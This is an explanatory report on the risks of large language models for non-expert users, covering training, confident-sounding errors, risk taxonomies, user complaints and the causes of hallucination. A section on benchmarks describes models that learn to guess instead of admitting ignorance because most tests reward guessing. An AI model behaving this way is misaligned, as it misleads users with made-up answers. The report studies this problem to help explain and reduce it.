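# Known risks of large language models and how to explain them to non-expert users

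## What a language model is and what counts as a risk

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on LLMs, and people now ask them questions they used to take to a search engine, a colleague or a doctor. Some of the answers are false and some are harmful in other ways. Researchers have classified these risks in several competing ways. Most users have no training in how LLMs work, and companies and lawmakers have tried to make up for that by telling them about the risks, usually in very few words.

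### From text to answer

Developers call the first stage of building an LLM pre-training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates it with a nursery rhyme. The program starts with "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. It compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so that "had" would be slightly more probable next time. The program then repeats the exercise with "Mary had". In practice, the model predicts tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens.

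The error in this process is called the loss, and it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the correct token is "had" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training reduces the loss across the whole body of text. The loss depends on how well the model predicts what people wrote, not on whether the text is true, so the model learns facts to the extent that people wrote them down correctly and often.

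To answer a question, the program makes the same kind of prediction, but without the checking. Given the start of a sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, it computes probabilities for the next token, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Always taking the top candidate produces stiff prose, so developers allow some randomness. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* gives the example of "peanut butter and", which will usually continue with "jelly" but could continue with "banana". This is why the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

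Google warns that an LLM is not a database and does not literally retrieve the text it learned from. OpenAI likewise says that its models keep no copies of their training text. That describes the design but doesn't guarantee that a model will never repeat its training data. OpenAI also removes duplicate passages to reduce that risk, so some repetition evidently happens. Comparing an LLM to a phone keyboard that suggests the next word understates what it can do. CSET points out that anyone who had to predict the next line of a maths textbook would do better with some mathematics, and training puts the same pressure on the model. Experts disagree strongly about whether to call the result understanding.

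A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor chatbot. It continues text, so it may well add to a request for computer code instead of writing the code, and it reproduces the internet's nastier material along with the rest. Developers therefore train it further. Google describes two steps. First, the model trains on examples of excellent answers that experts have written or reviewed. Then people compare and rate alternative answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers as the raters would. They then adjust the LLM's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process favours what Google calls "the most widely preferred responses". These are often correct, but raters will not mark an answer down for a mistake they do not notice.

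Google last updated that account in July 2024, and the later stages of training have become more important since. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that its current models go through substantial further training, which aims to make them act in line with a written statement of values that the company calls a constitution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international team of researchers, says that gains in ability increasingly come from what developers do after the initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it answers. The model often uses this extra computing power to write out step-by-step working before it replies.

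Many chatbots can also search the web or read files the user supplies. To search, the chatbot sends a query, and the results are added to the text the LLM uses to predict its answer. This can help a lot with recent or obscure facts. But the LLM still writes the answer, and Google lists three places where errors can occur: the query, the interpretation of the results, and their use in the answer.

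### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a common blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Generally they should not, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and anyone considering it should talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. A current chatbot will very probably get this right, because so many people have written about taking these two drugs together.

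A user might instead ask about combining two medicines that hardly anyone has written about. Google calls subjects with too little reliable text for good predictions "data voids". Unless its later training has made it likely to decline, the program still computes probabilities, picks a token and continues. "Yes, you can take these together" and "No, these two can cause bleeding" are equally grammatical, and they appear at the same speed and in the same helpful tone because the same process and further training shaped both. Google acknowledges that LLMs can generate inaccurate information "confidently and convincingly". A pharmacist who is unsure tends to pause or look up the answer, and people are used to reading such signs, but a chatbot's answer may not contain any.

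Telling a correct answer from an incorrect one requires a source outside the conversation. When Anthropic tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up online, it could mark each reply as right, wrong or declined because it had the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, got more questions right than the model before it and also slightly more wrong. A person at home has no answer key, and asking the chatbot to check itself may only produce more text of the same kind. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes a lawyer who submitted to a court precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

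### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

People often use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In the medicine example, it is a chatbot that can give a false answer about medicines in the same tone as a true one. Harm is the damage itself, which here is the bleeding. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3* page shows that the EU's AI Act defines risk in the same way.

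The likelihood breaks down into steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(harm) = P(false answer) × P(the person acts on it) × P(injury follows)

As a hypothetical example, suppose one answer in a hundred is false, half the people who get a false answer act on it, and one in twenty of those is harmed. A person who asks one question then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmed. Even at that low rate, about 250 people would be harmed over a million such questions.

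Developers can work on the first factor. A statement to users mainly affects the second, and it can backfire. Someone who has learned to disregard the chatbot altogether will also disregard it when it correctly warns about bleeding. The important measure is therefore whether people act on the true answers and not on the false ones, which is different from how much they trust the system. False alarms also do harm, because a person who is wrongly told that a prescribed medicine interacts badly with another may stop taking something they need.

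The severity of an error depends far more on the question than on the chatbot. An error rate of one in a hundred hardly matters for film release dates, but people can also ask a general-purpose chatbot questions where more is at stake. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people may use the same system to make sense of a test report and to get advice on medication.

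An incident is something that has actually happened. The best-known definition comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), drafted for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm may be to people's health, including their mental health, to critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters in the medicine case because a chatbot does not physically give anyone a pill. If the person takes both medicines and bleeds, that is an incident, and if they die or are seriously injured, it is a serious incident.

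If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine and a pharmacist steps in just in time, the result is a near miss. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "AI hazards", which they define as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Their term mainly describes events. In the plainer sense, a hazard is a source of possible harm, which includes the chatbot's tendency to make mistakes even when nobody is asking it about medicines.

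The OECD also tracks incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software identifies them in international news coverage, from a feed of more than 150,000 articles a day. A stomach bleed that neither patient nor doctor connects with a chatbot will never make the news, so counts of reported incidents are a poor guide to how often private harms like this happen.

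### Who is asking

A non-expert user is someone who uses a chatbot without technical training in AI, even if they are an expert in another field. The lawyer with the imaginary precedents was one. A cardiologist is one too. They would catch the warfarin mistake but may know no better than anyone else why the chatbot made it.

About half of US adults used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely to use it (57%) as older adults (28%). Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had, so many people read AI-generated answers without ever opening a chatbot.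 Only about one in five adults felt extremely or very confident using chatbots.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults, 19% had used AI to understand and compare treatment options, which is the use closest to the medicine example. Among people who had asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About one in five of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, so advising them to ask their doctor is of limited use.

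Estimates vary because pollsters ask different questions. A second KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier Pew survey, which the US broadcaster PBS compared with the first KFF poll, found that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Together, the polls suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of American adults use AI for health information, with the higher figures more recent.

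The May poll also found that 56% of people were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. KFF did not test whether they could. Some of that confidence may come from medical knowledge or a habit of checking elsewhere, but how an answer reads is not a safe basis for it.

### Disclosures and disclaimers

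A disclosure is any statement to users about a system's nature, limits or risks. Cleaveland and Newman, of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, saw its purpose as helping people make informed decisions about whether and how much to use a chatbot. They thought disclosures in 2023 fell well short of this. For its GPT-4 model, OpenAI had published a 60-page system card, a technical document on the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. ChatGPT's opening screen gave users three brief limitations: the system might occasionally produce incorrect information, it might produce harmful or biased content, and it had limited knowledge of events after 2021.

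A disclaimer is a disclosure of a particular kind, fixed and general, the same for every answer. The familiar case is "AI can make mistakes", which, as Zhou and colleagues describe, sits at the bottom of the chat window in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In its legal sense the word means a statement that limits what somebody is answerable for. If the advice about the two medicines proves false and the patient sues, the company can point to the line at the bottom of the window. (Whether a court would accept the argument is another matter.)

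A warning can serve to limit liability or to inform a user's choice. Showing it on the screen may be enough for the legal purpose. To inform the choice of a user with a sore back, the warning has to be something they notice, understand and can use in deciding what to do next. "This chatbot does not know what else you take, and a pharmacist can check" would probably do that better than "AI can make mistakes", though it would be irrelevant under a recipe.

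A single warning may both inform users and put on record that the company gave notice. For example, an OpenAI help page warns that ChatGPT "will occasionally make up facts". This tells users something true and important about the product that some of them did not know. Readers cannot tell from the wording which purpose OpenAI had in mind, and it may well have had both.

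## How the risks have been classified

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of taxonomies that classify AI risks by a principle such as what causes them or what harm they do. These taxonomies cover many of the same risks but group them differently, so the same mishap may fall under different headings in two of them.

### Six areas of risk

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They finished in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) revised the list in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* and explained how they had compiled it. They had held workshops at DeepMind to think up risks, then searched research, policy papers and news reports for any they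 had missed.

The revised list starts with discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. A model trained on internet text learns the stereotypes that text contains. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. They also include models' poorer performance in some languages in this category. One example is Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers but for which nobody had systematically created labelled training data.

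Information hazards arise when a model reveals something true that can hurt someone. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, produced people's phone numbers and email addresses without malicious prompting. Misinformation harms come from false or poor answers, such as a wrong dose or a wrong account of traffic law in a country where the user is about to drive.

Malicious uses are deliberate attempts to do harm with the model, such as producing propaganda in bulk. Human-computer interaction harms come from the conversation itself. People who see a chatbot as similar to a person may rely on it when that is unsafe, or tell it things they would otherwise keep private. The last area, environmental and socioeconomic harms, includes energy use, worse jobs, lost income for artists and unequal access to the benefits.

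Weidinger and colleagues also classed each risk as "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if they had no such evidence yet but thought it likely enough to deserve attention. The 2022 version has ten headings of each kind, although it still gives the total as 21. It classes every risk under discrimination and misinformation as observed. Under malicious uses, it classes only disinformation as observed, and fraud, help with cyberattacks and mass surveillance as anticipated. It also classes overreliance on chatbots as anticipated.

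They expected risks to move into the "observed" group, and some have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented. But a risk counts as observed once the harm has happened, regardless of how often it happens or how bad it is. The list also leaves out benefits, so it can't show whether a model does more harm than good.

The six areas don't follow a single principle. Misinformation is a kind of output, malicious use depends on somebody's intention, and the interaction harms depend on the kind of product. If a user trusts a chatbot too much and acts on a false answer, the case belongs in at least two areas.

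### The MIT repository

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the competing lists, collecting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. In April 2024 the team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions to show them the likely candidates first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more relevant documents, leaving 9,343 records unscreened. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts continued to recommend documents until December 2025, and 31 of those also qualified.

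The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from these documents, as close to word for word as they could. They then adapted existing taxonomies until they could sort most of the entries. They based their classification by type of harm on Weidinger and colleagues' list. Six of its seven domains resemble the six areas in that list, with security added to privacy. The seventh covers failures and limitations of AI systems, including systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's or break down in unfamiliar conditions. The seven domains contain 24 subdomains, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page defines each in a few lines.

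A second classification sorts the same risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. The frameworks attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. Most risks (62%) arose after release and 13% arose before it, while the rest spanned both periods or had no clear timing.

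A false answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin is unintentional and comes after release, but the cause of any harm is harder to classify because the answer does harm only if a person acts on it. The repository uses "other" for risks that arise from interactions between people and AI systems, and for risks whose cause a framework doesn't make clear. Slattery and colleagues note that existing frameworks rarely explained how such interactions produce harm.

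The number of entries on a subject in the repository reflects how much attention authors have paid to it and how finely they have divided it, not how dangerous it is. If one framework lists ten kinds of cyberattack and mentions bad medical advice once, it adds ten entries on cyberattacks and one on medical advice, regardless of how many people each harms. A broad category and its subcategories can also each count as entries. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 risk categories by including nine more frameworks, so the increase does not mean that AI had become more dangerous.

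Gaps in the count are equally hard to interpret. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks covered the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. That may be because the risk is small, or just because it is new. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity.

Counting incidents gets closer to actual harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the OECD's incident records up to the end of August 2026 by type of harm, and finds harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. The records still depend on what the news reports. The paper's percentages are shares of all harm labels, so an incident with several labels would count more than an incident with one.

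### Lists for organisations and governments

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines 12 risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. Several also appear in the other lists: data privacy, harmful bias, environmental impacts, hateful or dangerous content, and "confabulation", which is NIST's word for hallucination. (Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" makes the software sound human.) NIST also lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, abusive sexual imagery, cyberattacks, and threats to intellectual property and to the reliability of public information. The remaining two are "human-AI configuration", which includes overreliance and emotional entanglement, and "value chain and component integration", which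 concerns parts and data that a company gets from suppliers.

NIST's 2024 list includes only risks with existing evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The list is still current. NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the general framework from 2023, but it still lists the July 2024 document there as the profile for generative AI.

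The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out because it covers only risks that emerge as the most capable systems improve, and it refers readers to other bodies for the rest. A reader who compared the two editions without noticing the change in scope might wrongly conclude that privacy is no longer a problem.

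### What users complain about

Experts wrote all of these lists, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied what people said about chatbots on Reddit. They collected discussions posted on 51 Reddit forums between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025, and filtered them down to 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. An LLM then picked out each reported problem and assigned it to one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's general framework, which are different from the 12 risks above. On 200 samples that the researchers had also sorted by hand, the LLM chose the same category 87% of the time.

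Most complaints were that the chatbots didn't work properly. On average across the seven chatbots, 61.3% of reports fell under "valid and reliable", which included factual errors and inconsistent answers. Another 16.1% concerned accountability and transparency, and 10.1% concerned security and resilience, which also covers unstable service. Safety made up about 6%, fairness 4.5%, privacy 4% and explainability 1%. The smallest shares are uncertain because about one in eight classifications was wrong.

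ChatGPT drew more complaints about safety, including its psychological influence, than expected by chance. Gemini drew more complaints than expected about privacy, and Claude about disruptions. These differences reflect what people chose to post, so they don't show which product is most dangerous.

People on Reddit are also not typical non-expert users. Of the 51 forums, 31 were devoted to AI or to a particular chatbot. More fundamentally, people can only report problems they have noticed. One user complained that ChatGPT had suggested switching off a security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger. Someone who didn't know enough to object would have followed the advice and posted nothing. Unequal treatment is even harder to spot, because each person normally sees only the answers they receive. The low figures for fairness and privacy are therefore weak evidence of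 how much harm of those kinds occurs.

### One false accusation, several headings

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a local teacher, and it falsely replies that the teacher has a conviction for theft. This is misinformation under Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, but it is also a claim about a private person's life. In their section on information hazards, they warn that false inferences about someone can lead to discrimination if others believe them.

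Different lists put defamation in different categories. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a guide for people who build AI models, describes three risk areas used by the makers of the model Llama 2, who put defamation under hateful and harmful activities, along with self-harm and eating disorders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the deliberate use of AI-generated content for defamation under malicious use, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

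The answer changes with the question one asks, as a few variations on the case show.

| What happens | Cause | Damage | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely tells a parent that the teacher is a thief | AI system, unintentional | Reputation, perhaps a job | The teacher, who was not using the chatbot |
| An enemy has a chatbot write the same accusation and posts it | Human, intentional | Reputation, perhaps a job | The teacher |
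| A chatbot reveals the teacher's real home address | AI system, unintentional | Privacy, perhaps physical safety | The teacher |
| A chatbot falsely tells a patient that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together | AI system, unintentional, with the patient acting on the answer | Bleeding | The user |

Risks can be grouped by cause, damage or victim, and the same case can fall into different groups. For example, a chatbot might give a user false medical advice, it might falsely accuse a teacher when answering a parent, or an enemy of the teacher might use it to write a false accusation. Grouping by cause puts the first two cases together because both are the chatbot's errors, and a more accurate model would help with both. It would not help with the third, because the enemy wants the accusation to be false. Grouping by damage puts the two accusations together, as the teacher would, because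 both harm the teacher. Grouping by victim separates the medical case from the other two because only there is the person harmed also the person reading the chatbot's answer. The teacher doesn't see the answer given to the parent, so a disclaimer on it could protect the teacher only by making the parent more careful.

NIST had the same difficulty classifying risks. In a footnote, it suggests grouping its 12 risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and risks to society, but it lists data privacy under all three. It also puts human-AI configuration, which includes becoming too attached to a chatbot, under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", the same category as seeking help to build a weapon.

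Real complaints can be just as hard to classify. A ChatGPT user with cancer wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had seemed to suggest that a better diet and more exercise could have prevented the illness. Li and colleagues classified this under fairness, as a stereotype about ill people. It could also count as poor medical information or emotional harm.

### What a user can do about each

None of the lists sorts risks by what a chatbot's user can do about them. That would probably be the most useful way to sort them for non-expert users, because a warning is only worth giving if someone can act on it.

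Users have the most control over false answers and overreliance. They can check a claim about medicines with a pharmacist before acting on it, and they can choose not to treat the chatbot's approval of a plan as a second opinion. They have partial control over privacy, since they can decide what to type into a chatbot but can't remove what other people have posted about them from a model's training text. They have little control over bias, although knowing about it may make them warier of an answer about a group of people.

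Malicious use can harm people whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. It describes these harms as well documented but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, it adds that many of the tools are free or cheap and "require no technical expertise". Weidinger and colleagues had foreseen scams in which an LLM writes a personal message to each target and continues the conversation over several exchanges.

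Models also make propaganda less work to produce. A model can write hundreds of versions of a text, and a person only has to choose the best. Someone can also use a model to flood a website with invented comments and make an opinion look popular, much as automated submissions undermined a public consultation in 2017. In experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

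It also reports evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A warning at the bottom of a chat window does not protect people from these risks. Someone who gets an urgent request for money in a relative's voice can hang up and ring the relative back, but that advice has to reach everyone with a phone. Developers, platforms and the police are responsible for most of the remaining work.

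The social and environmental risks are more diffuse. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues thought widespread unemployment was relatively unlikely in the short to medium term, based on the effects of industrial robots. They worried more that AI would create a few very well-paid jobs and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output for offensive content. They were assessing much weaker systems than today's. They also thought models might produce passable substitutes for artists' work without breaching copyright, leaving artists with less income and no legal claim.

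Weidinger and colleagues report that training DeepMind's model Gopher produced an estimated 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back. They expected answering questions to eventually use more energy than training. Making models more efficient may not reduce total energy use, since cheaper computing can lead people to do more of it. One user asking fewer questions makes almost no difference. Companies and governments make the main decisions, such as where the electricity comes from and what carbon costs. People can influence those decisions as voters and customers, but to do so they need a different kind of information from a warning beside an answer.

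### Who the lists are for

Users learn little from the taxonomies because most were written for other readers. NIST's document helps organisations manage risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to help policymakers. Slattery and colleagues offer guidance to developers and technology managers, policymakers and regulators, auditors, and researchers. They suggest, for example, that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This suits a company, which has to consider every kind of failure across millions of conversations, but it is less useful to a person at home who is assessing one answer.

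In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues suggested an order for reading their report to people who knew nothing about language models, and they illustrated each risk with an invented exchange between a person and a model. Newcomers can understand these examples more easily than the category names. But the suggested order still begins with the abstract and introduction, and readers finish with a list of 21 risks and no indication of which one applies to the question they are about to ask.

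At least two of NIST's 12 headings, confabulation and human-AI configuration, apply to the person with the sore back, but neither name would lead them to call a pharmacist.

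## False and made-up answers

NIST's term "confabulation" and the more common "hallucination" both mean plausible output that is false or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on. An answer can have one of these faults without the other. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong birthday for a real person, which is a factual error. When summarising a tenancy agreement, it might include a clause that isn't there, which makes the summary unfaithful to the document even if most agreements contain such a clause.

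Researchers tend to define "hallucination" to suit their problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, study chatbots that speak for a company or a hospital, so they ask whether the output is faithful to the relevant source, policy or evidence. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework that doesn't consider truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

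### Four borderline cases

In late May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. It named Francis, who had died in April. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, includes this example. Here, the answer counts as a hallucination because it was false, even though it agreed with years of text about Pope Francis. A definition based only on the training documents would not count it. Access to newer sources should help with this kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

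An accurate summary of a false document is harder to classify. Suppose a leaflet wrongly states that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together. A chatbot that answers "According to this leaflet, they are safe together" has summarized it faithfully, but if it leaves out "according to this leaflet", it makes a false claim about medicine. Either answer endangers a patient who acts on it. Something similar happened when Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The chatbot drew on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as fact.

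A model with no information about someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. A correct guess isn't a hallucination, and a test will mark it correct. But the same process almost always produces a wrong date, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Fiction written on request is not a hallucination either, at least until someone uses it outside the story. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for bad-faith litigation after a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists this under fabricated exhibits, but if the lawyer asked for a fable, ChatGPT did what it was asked to do.

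(An answer that goes along with a user's mistaken belief is false too, but it comes from the tendency to agree, which is a separate problem.)

### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, show that pre-training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They compare writing an answer with an easier job, which is to look at a finished answer and mark it valid or invalid. Any language model can do the marking, because one can look up how probable it makes each answer and treat the probable ones as valid. So if the marking is hard, the writing must go wrong as well. They test the marker on an equal mix of valid statements and errors, and prove roughly this:

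rate of wrong output ≥ 2 × rate of wrong markings

The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pre-training pushes models toward good calibration.

Birthdays are the clearest example because no pattern connects a name with a date. A marker who has never come across a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is right, and will be wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so a model that always offers a date for such people will nearly always be wrong, as one would expect with 364 wrong dates for each right one.

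To estimate how often such questions come up, they use a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Corrections in their formula lower this figure by only about one percentage point with a billion training examples, provided the model is calibrated.

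Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many places. Similarly, they are more likely to be right about taking warfarin with ibuprofen than about combining two medicines that hardly anyone has written about. The 20% bound doesn't carry over directly to drug combinations, because related drugs often behave alike, which gives models some pattern to learn.

Models can also give false answers to questions that don't depend on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed to answer correctly. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the user's prompt, while an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. The model probably miscounted because it receives the word in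 chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat mistakes that people made in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that hallucination is not inevitable, though some writers have concluded that it is. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate. It would be too limited to make a good chatbot, but it shows that developers could train a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. That raises the question of why models still guess so much.

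"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep making up answers because most tests reward guessing. It examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point on a test that gives nothing for admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance, and developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess.

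The evidence for the claim about tests is weaker than for the result about rare facts, which is a proof. The claim about tests is an argument from incentives, backed by a survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues do not report training a model under different scoring to see whether it makes up fewer answers. The claim is still plausible, and students also guess in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers.

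### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the price of an error in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 95% chance of being right averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. With an 80% chance, it averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. At exactly 90%, the expected score for answering is zero, the same as for declining.

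At t = 0 there is no penalty and the test is an ordinary exam. At t = 0.5 an error costs as much as a right answer earns. (At t = 0.75 the formula gives 3. The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does. A threshold of t = 0.5 might be about right for film release dates, while drug interactions might need 0.99, at which one error cancels 99 right answers. Kalai and colleagues think this matching is impractical for general tests, since the harm depends on the problem and on who is asking. They would accept any threshold that the instructions state.

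The rule also depends on the model estimating its own chances of being right realistically. A model that acts as if it were 95% sure, but is right only 80% of the time, will answer and lose a point on average. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if the search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for saying so, a guess can still earn points.

### Several error rates for one model

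*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. It tests factual recall in a range of economically relevant fields, so it measures what a model can produce from its training, not what a chatbot could find online. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Scores range from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring is roughly the rule above with t = 0.5.

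In an autumn 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the index's description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined to answer the other 10%. The same results can produce three different error rates.

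| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 22 out of 100 | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of the questions it answered | 22 out of 90 | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right | 22 out of 32 | 69% |

The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. In June 2026 the rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The first figure does not mean that 94% of DeepSeek's answers are false, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly.

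A low hallucination rate can also mislead. In another ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It almost always declined to answer when it did not have the right answer, which is good, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions it can answer correctly. A program that declined every question would score 0%. A model that declines less often can give more right answers and more wrong ones, which explains the mixed result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's factual test.

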